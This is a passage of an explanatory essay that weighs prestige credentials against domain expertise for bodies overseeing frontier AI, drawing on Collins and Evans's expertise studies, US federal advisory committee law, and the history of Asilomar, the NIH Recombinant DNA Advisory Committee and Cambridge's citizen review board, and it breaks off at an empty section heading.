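# Prestige credentials versus domain expertise on bodies overseeing frontier AI research

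## What oversight bodies need from their members

An oversight body is a committee, board or panel that reviews risky research or technology on behalf of a government, a company or the public. Several now oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the research that produces them. Some are inside the companies that build the models, and some are inside governments. Whoever creates an oversight body has to choose its members. American science officials faced that choice over gene splicing in 1974, when the National Institutes of Health created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee.

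Two other American committees choose their members very differently. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology consists of about 30 elite scientists, engineers, university leaders and senior executives, all picked by the president. *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), a study of the council's history, describes a remit that runs from energy to national security. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has a narrower job, recommending which vaccines Americans should get. A celebrated physicist would suit the president's council very well but would have little to offer on the hepatitis B vaccine. Filling a seat on the vaccine committee used to take about two years, according to *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026), a legal summary from Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families. The process involved outreach to professional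 organizations, letters of recommendation and a detailed review by a steering committee.

The physicist's fame is a prestige credential, meaning a mark of general standing such as a major prize, high office or a famous name. Such a credential does not itself show knowledge of the risk under review. Domain expertise is knowledge of the specific technique and its hazards, enough to find a fault that the people under review have missed or left out. Many people have both, since prizes usually reward expertise in some subject, but problems arise when that subject is not the one under review.

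### Contributory and interactional expertise

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) provides useful terms for describing how much a member must know. It distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to follow and question a field's specialists without being able to do their work.

Collins and Evans's example of contributory expertise is a group of sheep farmers with no credentials. After the Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and government scientists had to work out how to manage the sheep there. The local farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, and had decades of experience with animals exposed to waste from the nearby Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. A committee that required a doctorate would have excluded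 them, yet Collins and Evans, drawing on fieldwork by the sociologist Brian Wynne, judged that their expertise in some respects exceeded that of the government's scientists. The scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice.

Collins is the standard example of interactional expertise. He spent years among physicists who were building detectors for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space-time, though he could not do their calculations or help with the apparatus. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether noise tests on a 40-metre prototype justified building $100 million machines four kilometres long. Barish argued that the prototype was already quiet enough and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running in the "power-recycled" configuration, which the big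 machines would need to get enough light. It had not. When Collins asked whether that configuration could add noise of its own, Barish said "Of course," though he regarded such noise as a technical nuisance and not a fundamental obstacle.

Collins and Evans (2015) reprint this exchange in *Expertise Revisited I* to show how demanding interactional expertise is. They warn that a clear explanation can make people feel they understand a science when they do not. In the exchange, Collins, an outsider, found the step that the person in charge had passed over, which is close to what an oversight body would want from a member. But he was working from the objections of a disaffected scientist inside the project.

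Collins later tested how far this sort of understanding went. A gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field, and nine other specialists read the disguised answers. Seven could not tell which answers were Collins's, and two took him for the physicist. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports a 2015 test with eight new questions, more kinds of respondents, several sets of markers and a maximum score of 32.

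| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 physicists in other fields | Marks from 2 social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 18 | 19 |

The astronomers worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, yet they did barely better than social scientists. The best of them said he had relied on seminars, popular articles and papers he had read as a member of peer review and policy committees. That is roughly the preparation an eminent scientist from a neighbouring field brings to a panel, and the astronomers' average mark was just above "unconvincing". The sample was tiny and covered only one field, so the result is suggestive at best. But it is hard to reconcile with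 the idea that a distinguished scientist can pick up any technical subject from the briefing papers.

The right-hand columns of the table also show that markers from outside the field could hardly tell the experts from everybody else (one of the two outside physicists marked almost at random). An appointing authority, the person or body that chooses the members and can usually remove them, is often in the same position. A minister or chief executive who cannot judge expertise directly has an obvious reason to rely on prizes and job titles instead.

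Expertise also becomes outdated. Collins once thought the physicists were all wrong on a question, then discovered that his own answer had been right a decade earlier but no longer was. Eminent people who left the laboratory long ago to run institutions face the same risk, and may have nobody to correct them.

Collins and Evans see a role for distinguished outsiders. Managers of large scientific projects seldom have contributory expertise in everything they supervise, but they have had it in a related science and know what it involves. Collins and Evans call this "referred expertise". It is a decent qualification for chairing a panel of specialists, but a much weaker one for finding faults oneself.

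### For and against eminent members

Eminent members make a body credible to people who cannot assess its reasoning, and they can get its advice heard. *Public advocates, private advisors* draws on archives and 19 interviews with former members of the president's council, and describes members' eminence and private networks as factors that can make officials more likely to take up a recommendation. President Obama's council met 46 times. Each meeting had a closed portion, which he reportedly attended with some regularity, giving members more time with a president than most specialists get.

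Another argument for appointing prestigious members is that their positions are more secure. A Nobel laureate who falls out with a government or a company keeps the prize and will probably find another platform, whereas a mid-career researcher may lose the next grant. This security does seem to make a quarrel less risky for the laureate, but he or she may still avoid one, particularly if it would end the access that comes with the seat.

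The same eminence is useful to the appointing authority. *Public advocates, private advisors* distinguishes between an instrumental use of advisers, where the government wants their advice, and a symbolic use, where it wants their prestige to justify or delay a decision. The president's council has served both purposes, and the balance between them has changed from one administration to the next. Barbara Schaal, who served under Obama, called the council a "reflection of the executive branch". The figurehead is the extreme case of symbolic use, a member or body that lends its name to an enterprise without affecting its decisions.

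Interactional expertise also takes time to acquire. Collins spent about ten years going to nearly every conference and workshop that gravitational-wave physicists held to gain his. An eminent member could in principle learn a new field the same way, but university presidents and senior executives are among the people least likely to have the time.

Deference can also make doubtful points harder to settle. In September 2015, while physicists were checking what proved to be the first detection of a gravitational wave, one of them told Collins that a doubtful point would be hard to settle because of who believed it: "people have enough respect for him that they will not blow him off". These were specialists arguing within their own field. Deference is presumably stronger on a mixed panel, where most members cannot check what a famous colleague says.

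Specialists also rely on reputation, not always to their credit. In 1996 Joe Weber, who had lost his standing over earlier claims to have found gravitational waves, published a paper reporting new evidence for them. Collins asked around and found nobody else who had read it. The physicists were probably right to ignore the paper. An outsider would not have known that, but might have read it.

### The specialist's stake

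The people who know a hazard best usually work with it, and they want the work to continue. Specialists are therefore better able than famous generalists to find faults, but may have more reason not to look for them. Members are independent if they have no personal stake in the decision and cannot be punished by the organizations they oversee or the authority that appointed them. Gage (1977), in *The Federal Advisory Committee System*, observed that experts often depend on grants and contracts from the agencies or industries their advice affects. Gage did not think that money dictates opinions. An academic with industry funding might well reach conclusions the industry dislikes, but would probably take care not to endanger the funding.

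A stake can have a cruder effect when the whole committee shares it. Gage describes a committee advising the US Coast Guard whose members all came from the oil industry, the shipping industry or the federal government. It recommended against double bottoms on large oil tankers, and the Coast Guard wrote its advice almost directly into a proposed rule. A panel is captured when its decisions regularly serve the people it oversees, or the official who appointed it, at the expense of its stated purpose. One recommendation cannot show a regular pattern, but it is what an outsider would expect to see from a captured panel.

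A prestigious host institution does not guarantee that a panel will have the right expertise or be free of bias. The National Academy of Sciences, the most eminent scientific body in the United States, once convened a panel on coal miners' lung disease that included no miners. Gage judged that its members leaned heavily towards mine management and lacked the background to analyse the disease's social effects, which was part of their task. The Academy disagreed with Gage but did not elaborate.

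### The parts of a selection rule

A selection rule is the whole set of terms on which a body gets and keeps its members. It covers a good deal more than qualifications:

- Who appoints, and whether anyone else must agree.
- How candidates come to notice. Gage found that US agencies rarely announced vacancies and tended to recruit through an "old boy" network. When the Bureau of Radiological Health invited public nominations for three committees, it received 39, 14 and 55.
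- Who is eligible and whom the rule excludes, for instance people with a financial interest.
- Whether it reserves seats. Some rules call for lay members, whom the appointing authority chooses because they do not work in the field under review. Others call for unaffiliated members, who have no tie to the institution under review but may well be specialists.
- Whether members give their own judgement or speak for a group.
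- How long they serve and whether they can return. Terms on federal committees averaged about three years when Gage wrote, but some had no fixed end.
- Who can dismiss them, and on what grounds.

Dismissing members can undo everything listed above. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the immunization committee, and Georgetown CCF notes that he named the first replacements two days later. The two-year search had protected the quality of new members but did not protect sitting members from removal.

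### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The US Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because federal advisory committees were multiplying without much supervision and special interests had too much influence over officials through them. The Act requires each committee to have a charter, generally renewable every two years, and to hold meetings that are open to the public, with some exceptions. Membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee has to perform. The Act also calls for safeguards so that advice is not "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest" (GSA, *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, 2013).

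The Act does not define balance. Gage complained that agencies focused on geography, race and sex, which were less contentious than members' employers and funders, and that the clause on undue influence had no enforcement provision.

The capacity in which a member serves affects what the body needs from them. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004), a review by the audit office of Congress, explains that some members join as "special government employees". They give their own best judgement, and the agency must check them for conflicts of interest, although the appointing official can waive a conflict if the need for the person outweighs it. Others join to represent an industry, a union or another interest group. The agency doesn't check them for conflicts because they are expected to share their group's bias.

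Members can defensibly serve as representatives or as independent advisers if everyone knows which role they hold. GAO found that the Departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior appointed most or all of their members as representatives, including people whose independent advice they wanted. Those people were listed as representing a field of expertise, so they were not checked for conflicts of interest. Across the government, only about 35 percent of some 62,000 committee members were special government employees, who are subject to those checks. Of the nine departments and agencies GAO examined, only the Environmental Protection Agency consistently gathered enough information about its special government employees to judge their points of view.

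Courts have mostly let agencies decide what balance means. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, a leading case from 1989, consumer groups objected that a federal food safety committee had no consumer representatives. The trial judge threw the case out because the groups had offered "no specific evidence" that the committee left out their views, according to Edwards's partial dissent on appeal.

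In a much less deferential ruling in March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy treated competence as part of balance. He found that only 6 of the immunization committee's 15 new members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, and reasoned that a committee of non-experts could not represent a fair balance of views within the relevant science. He suspended the appointments pending a full decision. It is unclear how much of his ruling will last. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the chief appeals judge said in October that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. The committee had not met since the ruling.

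### Four tests

Company boards, government panels and gene-splicing committees differ in so many ways that comparing them takes some common questions. Four are simple enough to put to any of them:

1. Could the members find a fault themselves, or did they depend on what the people under review chose to tell them?
2. Did they have a stake in the outcome?
3. Could anyone remove them for an unwelcome decision?
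4. Did the body ever change a decision against the wishes of those it oversaw?

The answers come mostly from case histories and partly from statistical studies of panels. The last question is the hardest to answer fairly. Researchers who expect a strict review may drop or soften a plan before submitting it, so an effective body can have few recorded cases of overruling anyone. A body that does overrule people may be wrong to do so, so a "yes" is evidence of influence but not of good judgement.

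Members can also get credit for what their body's powers achieved. A body without powers will look ineffective whoever sits on it. The president's council and the immunization committee are both advisory, but federal statutes tie insurance coverage to the committee's recommendations, so its votes have consequences that the council's reports lack. If the vaccine specialists seem to have achieved more than the famous generalists, the statutes may explain most of the difference.

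A body's powers can also change over time. The US Preventive Services Task Force issues recommendations on preventive health care. A February 2026 order in *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al.* (Murphy, 2026) quoted the Supreme Court's view that the task force "ceased to be an advisory committee" in 2010. Congress made its recommendations binding that year.

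## Scientists write rules for their own technique, 1974–1976

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, explained the procedure in *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976). Enzymes cut the DNA of both organisms so that the loose ends fit together. One piece, the vector, usually comes from a virus or from a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that many bacteria have in addition to their chromosome. It carries the foreign gene into a host cell, often the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and the gene multiplies as the host divides. Biologists wanted pure copies of genes to study, and hoped that bacteria might one day produce insulin. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut, where it can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Some scientists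 feared that a laboratory strain with genes for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or with DNA from a tumour virus, would escape and pass that DNA on. Nobody knew of such a case, and NIH described the hazards as speculative.

### The pause of 1974

One of the first objections came from a specialist in another laboratory. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to warn against putting such genes into a bacterium that grows in people's intestines. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs these events from archives, tapes and interviews. Donald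 Fredrickson was also a participant. He became director of NIH in July 1975 and approved the first guidelines.

At a conference in the summer of 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, revealed how easily one enzyme could splice DNA of different origins. On the last morning, the scientists still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study committee. Maxine Singer, who co-chaired the conference, suggested that Berg lead it. Berg chose the other members, including James Watson, who had won a Nobel Prize for his part in discovering the structure of DNA. Seven scientists met for one day in April 1974, and four more later added their signatures: Boyer, Stanley Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness.

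In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. It asked only that researchers "carefully weigh" plans to put animal DNA into plasmids or bacterial viruses. It also called for an international meeting and for an NIH advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.

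The signers' own research included both experiments the letter asked scientists to pause and experiments covered by its milder request. Cohen and Boyer had just made new plasmids with antibiotic resistance, and Berg worked with a tumour virus, so the pause stopped work that they were unusually well placed to do. The milder request covered animal DNA, and the letter's notes cite unpublished experiments with fruit-fly DNA by Hogness, Davis and Boyer. Those three signed after the smaller group had settled its recommendations, which makes it less likely that the request was softened to protect their work. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that the smaller group had disagreed about animal DNA because the category included experiments with very different risks.

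The signers could not stop anybody, but scientists generally observed the pause. One enzyme supplier told Singer's laboratory, in an enclosed notice, not to use the enzymes for the deferred experiments. In Britain, the Medical Research Council effectively banned those experiments. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, stopped some of his own work and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. The signers' reputations presumably helped, since a similar letter from eleven unknown researchers would have been much easier to ignore.

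### Asilomar

The international meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Peterson counts 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Berg took suggestions but made the final list of invitations himself. Fredrickson describes the scientists as molecular biology's elite.

Most of the scientists knew more about genes than about infection. Norton Zinder, one of the signers of the 1974 letter, later recalled that most early users of the technique had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology. They had not learned the usual methods for protecting themselves from infection, let alone the public. On the second day of the Asilomar conference, Ephraim Anderson, a British doctor who had traced typhoid outbreaks, asked the members of the working group on plasmids to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause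 epidemics. They admitted that they probably all had too little. The group's long report on classifying hazards later served as a template for the NIH guidelines.

Philippe Kourilsky, a molecular biologist from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, noticed that the conference had no ecologists with a global point of view. Few critics of the research attended either. The organizers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist and member of the activist group Science for the People, but he could not come. He suggested a postdoctoral researcher from the group, but the organizers declined because they wanted senior participants. Members of the group, including Beckwith, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

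The argument over whether to resume became easier once participants stopped treating all experiments alike. They agreed to match precautions to estimated risk, and to use "biological containment", meaning hosts and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, had pressed that idea. Peterson sets out four levels, which this table simplifies:

| Containment | Examples of experiments | Main precautions |
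|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from primates, or purified DNA from viruses that do not cause cancer | Gloves, lower air pressure in the laboratory, weakened hosts and vectors |
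| High | Some work with highly dangerous disease organisms | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

The participants also wanted to postpone some experiments, including certain work with toxin genes and large-scale work with potentially harmful hybrids. They set aside the questions of whether anyone should develop the technique at all and how people might deliberately misuse it.

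On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists about negligence claims and workplace regulation. The organizers then worked through the night on a statement. Berg called for a vote on it the next day as the lunch bell rang, and only four or five people opposed it. They included Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, and Cohen, who objected that he had not seen the final wording. Eminence had determined who attended, but the two laureates could not block the statement.

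Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, had presented evidence that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Participants had little time to absorb such points at the conference, and Fredrickson notes that it took until 1977 for a later meeting to conclude that the strain's conversion into a dangerous gut pathogen was not a serious hazard. Including more specialists in infectious disease might well have produced looser rules on this question.

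### The first roster of the RAC

NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974, but it did not meet until just after Asilomar. It began with 12 members and soon had 15. The members' fields listed below come mostly from Peterson's biographical notes.

| Member | Institution | Field |
|---|---|---|
| DeWitt Stetten (chair) | NIH | Biochemistry and medicine |
| Edward Adelberg | Yale | Plasmids of *E. coli* |
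| Ernest Chu | Michigan | Human genetics and mutation |
| Roy Curtiss | Alabama | *E. coli*, including weakened strains |
| James Darnell | Rockefeller | Cell biology |
| Stanley Falkow | Washington | Plasmids and how bacteria cause disease |
| Donald Helinski | California, San Diego | Plasmids |
| David Hogness | Stanford | Chromosome mapping and gene isolation |
| John Littlefield | Johns Hopkins Hospital | Paediatrics and human genetics |
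| Jane Setlow | Brookhaven National Laboratory | DNA damage and repair |
| Waclaw Szybalski | Wisconsin | Bacterial viruses |
| Charles Thomas | Harvard | Biological chemistry |
| Elizabeth Kutter (joined later) | Evergreen State College | Bacterial viruses |
| Wallace Rowe (joined later) | NIH | Virology |
| John Spizizen (joined later) | Scripps Clinic | Microbiology |

Ten of the original 12 members appear on the Asilomar participant list, and none of the three later members do. Hogness was the only person on both the Academy committee and the RAC. Szybalski, who had voted against the Asilomar statement, joined a committee that recommended it to NIH as an interim rule.

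*Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in the magazine of Science for the People, charged that most members already used the technique or planned to, but gave no count. The charge clearly holds for Hogness, who was cloning fruit-fly genes, and for Curtiss, who had been constructing new plasmids before he stopped. Adelberg, Falkow, Helinski and Szybalski all specialized in plasmids or bacterial viruses, the technique's standard vectors, and would have had obvious uses for it. Six of the original 12 members therefore had a known or likely interest, without considering whether others planned to use the technique with animal cells. This makes "most" plausible, though the roster alone can't prove it.

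The members could find faults in a cloning experiment without relying on the applicant's explanation. Falkow knew how bacteria cause disease, and Curtiss knew how to weaken them. But the committee had no ecologist, epidemiologist, plant pathologist or specialist in laboratory safety. It also had no lay members, such as a lawyer, an ethicist or a representative of the technicians who would handle the cultures. Rowe, a virologist, joined only after the first meeting, although much of the worry had started with tumour viruses.

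Some of the members' employers had a financial stake as well. In August 1976 Fredrickson (1976) told the members in a letter that Stanford and the University of California had filed for a patent on a recombinant process, and that the University of Alabama might file too. Hogness, Helinski and Curtiss worked at those three universities. The patent application is evidence that more than scientific curiosity was at stake, though it does not show that any of the three men expected money.

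### Three drafts

In May 1975 the RAC appointed a subcommittee under Hogness to write detailed guidelines. He was an awkward choice because he was doing "shotgun" experiments, which meant breaking up fruit fly DNA and putting the pieces into bacteria, often without knowing what the genes did. One working group at Asilomar had placed shotgun experiments in its highest class of hazard. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY* (1977), Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and member of Science for the People, compared the arrangement to "having the chairman of General Motors write the specifications for safety belts". King's objection to the appointment was fair, but it is not evidence that Hogness wrote lenient terms for his own experiments.

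The full committee revised the Hogness draft at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, on 18 and 19 July. Several members were absent, including some who favoured stricter rules. Peterson argues that their absence affected the balance of the new version, which many scientists thought weaker than the Asilomar recommendations.

NIH circulated the draft and received many letters. Some correspondents thought it too strict, but most thought it too lax. Berg and other Asilomar participants were among the critics, and 48 biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop on bacterial viruses signed a joint protest. The rules would restrict the work of many of the objectors, which does not fit the simple charge that practitioners always protect their own freedom. They were probably worried about safety and also afraid that a weak document would provoke legislation.

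The committee read the letters and appointed a new subcommittee under Kutter, this time weighted towards more cautious scientists. Kutter studied bacterial viruses at a small public college and was far from the most famous person available. Her group wrote a third version in November.

The RAC then had to reconcile the Hogness, Woods Hole and Kutter texts. At its meeting in La Jolla, California, on 4 and 5 December, it used a "variorum edition" that set them out line for line. Members voted on each item separately, choosing among the three versions and often adding new wording. This prevented a single drafter from getting a whole package through.

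The committee also had better access to outside knowledge at La Jolla than at Woods Hole. Berg, Brenner, Cohen and Singer attended, along with Emmett Barkley, the head of laboratory safety at the National Cancer Institute. Journalists and observers from government agencies and drug companies watched. A workshop on weakened bacteria and vectors had ended the day before. The committee tightened the guidelines and sent them to Fredrickson for a decision.

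It's unclear how much of the tightening came from the RAC's membership. The new subcommittee mattered, but NIH appears to have made the change because outsiders had read the Woods Hole draft and objected. If the same committee had worked in private, the weaker version might have stood.

### The Director's Advisory Committee

Fredrickson wanted public comment before he issued anything, so he revived a dormant general committee that advised the NIH director and called it to a two-day meeting in February 1976. According to Peterson, only four of its 20 members were scientists familiar with molecular biology. One was Robert Sinsheimer, a prominent critic of the research who chaired the biology department at the California Institute of Technology. The committee also included two college students, two ethicists, a former presidential adviser on consumer affairs, the federal appeals judge David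 Bazelon, the provost of MIT and the president of the National Academy of Sciences. Fredrickson also invited former members and other scientific and public representatives.

The group included eminent generalists and people with a particular outside perspective. Few of them could have judged whether an experiment needed P2 or P3 containment, two of the four levels of physical precaution in the proposed guidelines. Fredrickson instead asked them whether the guidelines struck the right balance between responsibility to the public and freedom to pursue knowledge.

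According to NIH's account of the meeting and the correspondence after it, some commentators wanted scientists to prove that the danger was minimal and the benefits substantial, while others thought the guidelines already exaggerated the hazards. Scientists generally opposed federal regulations, but some public commentators wanted them. Fredrickson kept the rules as guidelines so that NIH could change them quickly, but promised at least as much opportunity for public comment as proposing regulations would have required.

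He also sent selected issues back to the RAC, which considered them in April. Fredrickson later told the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment (1977) that a number of changes followed. The broader committee therefore had some influence on the text, but the specialists were still responsible for turning its concerns into rules. The broader committee's effect on procedure was more visible. Peterson traces several later practices to the February meeting: time for public comment, a published summary, more time for written comments and a reply from the director.

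NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar statement in several respects. Fredrickson told the subcommittee that they required more containment for some experiments, prohibited more experiments outright and banned the release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

### The charge of self-regulation

Science for the People objected to both the membership and the question that members had agreed to answer. Park and Thacher thought that a panel of the technique's users made it a "foregone conclusion" that scientists would develop it extensively. Such a panel could argue about airlocks and weakened bacteria without asking who would benefit or whether other solutions to hunger and disease might work better. Park and Thacher politically opposed elite control over science, so their account is not neutral. But the organizers of Asilomar had set the wider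 questions aside, and NIH had asked the RAC for guidelines, not for a decision on whether to proceed.

Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on a citizens' review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, complained in a comment printed with Park and Thacher's article that supporters of the research relied on analogies, prior assumptions and extrapolation from a narrow base of data. NIH similarly acknowledged that confidence in the guidelines "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists". If the data were thin, practitioners had less of an advantage over outsiders than their technical knowledge suggested.

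Susan Wright, a faculty member at the University of Michigan, challenged the university's plans for a recombinant DNA facility in early 1976. She, several colleagues and local members of Science for the People raised enough interest that the university held a two-day public forum, which drew more than 600 people. The decision stayed with the university, whose two responsible faculty committees then approved the research almost unanimously, subject to the NIH guidelines.

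Supporters of the process could reply that somebody had to tell fairly safe experiments from dangerous ones, which required knowing which bacteria exchange genes, what a vector could do and whether a weakened host would really die. A panel of judges and consumer advocates would have had to ask the same molecular biologists. Berg still had this concern in 1978, when, according to the National Library of Medicine, he and other scientists protested the addition of several non-scientists to the RAC.

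This defence is persuasive for the grading of experiments, but much weaker as a reason to exclude everybody else. Pathogen specialists, ecologists and safety engineers could have contributed knowledge that most cloning researchers lacked. Outsiders could also have questioned the choice of evidence without knowing how to design a plasmid. Some scientists seem to have objected to outside scrutiny more generally. Park and Thacher quote Sidney Udenfriend, director of the Roche Institute for Molecular Biology, as fearing that if non-scientists could question DNA research, "we'll open ourselves up to all kinds of things".

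The process was public, as its defenders said. NIH announced the meetings, reporters attended them, and anyone could write in. This exposed the Woods Hole draft to criticism, which led to a stricter draft. But no outsider had a vote on the RAC. The people best able to respond to a technical draft were other biologists, so the openness worked best as a way for some biologists to check others.

RAC members had some protection from retaliation. Most worked for universities, and Peterson's history describes no dismissals or threats over the guidelines. But NIH chose the panel and funded the research, so a member who became unpopular there might have had reason to worry about a future grant, even if no one threatened them.

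The guidelines did restrict scientists who wanted to move faster. Powledge (1976), in *The Genetic Engineers Still Await Guidlines*, had already called the Asilomar restrictions severe and cumbersome, and the final rules were stricter. While Fredrickson deliberated, he received a warning that researchers were "close to mutiny" over the wait. So the RAC passes the test of changing what the people it oversaw could do, but many of those people had demanded restrictions. It's less clear that the RAC would have imposed such rules on a profession united against them.

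Practitioners also had a reason to accept fairly strict guidelines, since the alternative might have been a law they could not revise. In a January 1977 letter to Stetten, Hogness (1977) argued for the NIH guidelines and against proposed federal legislation. The guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded, but NIH had no statutory power over a company that paid for its own experiments, and no choice of RAC members could have changed that. In November 1976 the Environmental Defense Fund (1976) and the Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned the health secretary over regulation of the technology.

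## Citizens and trade unions on the panel, 1976–1984

No outsider had a vote on the RAC when it wrote the NIH guidelines. Within weeks of their release, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, looked for residents with no stake in the research and asked nine of them whether the guidelines were strict enough for Harvard and MIT. By the end of 1976 the British government had also set up a national advisory group, which included industrialists. It reserved seats for trade unions, as employees' representatives, because their members had a stake in the research.

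### The Harvard laboratory

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment, inside its biology building. Its public notice, printed among a local newspaper's classified advertisements in February 1976, did not mention recombinant DNA. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of how the Boston area regulated the technique, several Harvard biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch a university committee review the plan. In June a cover story in a local weekly reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

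The city council held two crowded hearings. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a film of the first, shows Vellucci telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople. He also demanded to know whether there was "zero risk of danger", which no laboratory could promise. Another councillor, David Clem, asked a better question, according to Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a study of how the dispute was recorded and remembered. Mark Ptashne, the biochemist behind the laboratory, wanted to use the technique to find out how the genes of higher organisms were arranged. Clem asked how Ptashne could rule out danger when he didn't yet know this. The question was not decisive, since a biologist might have replied that a feeble host will die whatever genes it carries, but it was reasonable and required no knowledge of biology.

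On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also voted to create the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

### Nine residents

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. In an August 1976 letter, he told the Cambridge city council that he had rejected two other designs. Some people had wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals, and he told reporters that such a panel would be a "debating society". Others had wanted biologists and geneticists. He said that the city had a problem because scientists disagreed, and that it would be extremely hard to find "knowledgeable scientists who did not have preconceived views on the subject". He also mentioned the danger of letting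 scientists control experiments in which they had an interest.

His case against a scientists' panel was weaker than it looked. A specialist in infectious disease who had no plans to clone anything could have known a good deal about the hazard without having a stake in the work. Sullivan in fact appointed one. Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, lists the members:

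| Member | Occupation or public role |
|---|---|
| Francis Comunale (chair) | Doctor and city commissioner of health and hospitals |
| Daniel Hayes (vice-chair) | Businessman, former mayor and councillor |
| John Brusch | Doctor certified in infectious diseases |
| Constance Hughes | Public health nurse and social worker |
| Sheldon Krimsky | Associate director of a policy programme at Tufts University |
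| William LeMessurier | Structural engineer |
| Sister Mary Lucille Banach | Secretary to a hospital's board of directors |
| Mary Nicoloro | Member of a neighbourhood committee and director of a family charity |
| Cornelia Wheeler | Former councillor who had chaired the health and hospitals committee |

Park and Thacher also mention a saleswoman and a homemaker, without naming them. Sullivan called all nine "laymen", which is true in that none of them worked with recombinant DNA. But three had medical or nursing backgrounds, and Brusch had training that most of the scientists at Asilomar lacked. Leber, drawing on work by the communication scholar Rae Goodell, argues that the board did not have the biological and technical expertise to assess the risk. That seems right about molecular biology, but it seems to understate what the board knew about infection.

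Scheffler describes one panel member, Krimsky, as aligned with the activists of Science for the People. Krimsky later wrote a history of the controversy, and Leber notes that reviewers at the time accused it of bias. One member's leanings don't mean the panel was captured, but Sullivan had rejected scientists because of such leanings.

The original chair gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, according to Park and Thacher. He was the health commissioner, and the board's job was to advise him. By January 1977 Hayes was chairing a board of eight.

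Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could ask the universities for laboratory plans and reports from their biohazard committees, and could hire consultants with his approval, but it had no power to decide anything. He expected an answer in two months, but the members met every two weeks for more than four months, in open and closed sessions, and heard about 75 hours of testimony. The witnesses included NIH officials, well-known advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People.

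The board cross-examined experts from both sides and thought of itself as a citizens' court. Park and Thacher add that all the members helped to define the unresolved issues, which kept a hierarchy from forming. Sullivan had kept the scientists involved in the dispute off the board, but its members spent months hearing them argue. This was probably the best part of the procedure, because each side had a reason to point out what the other had left out. The board's stated standard of proof was safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", though it can't have applied this very literally, because it let the research go ahead.

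### What the board added

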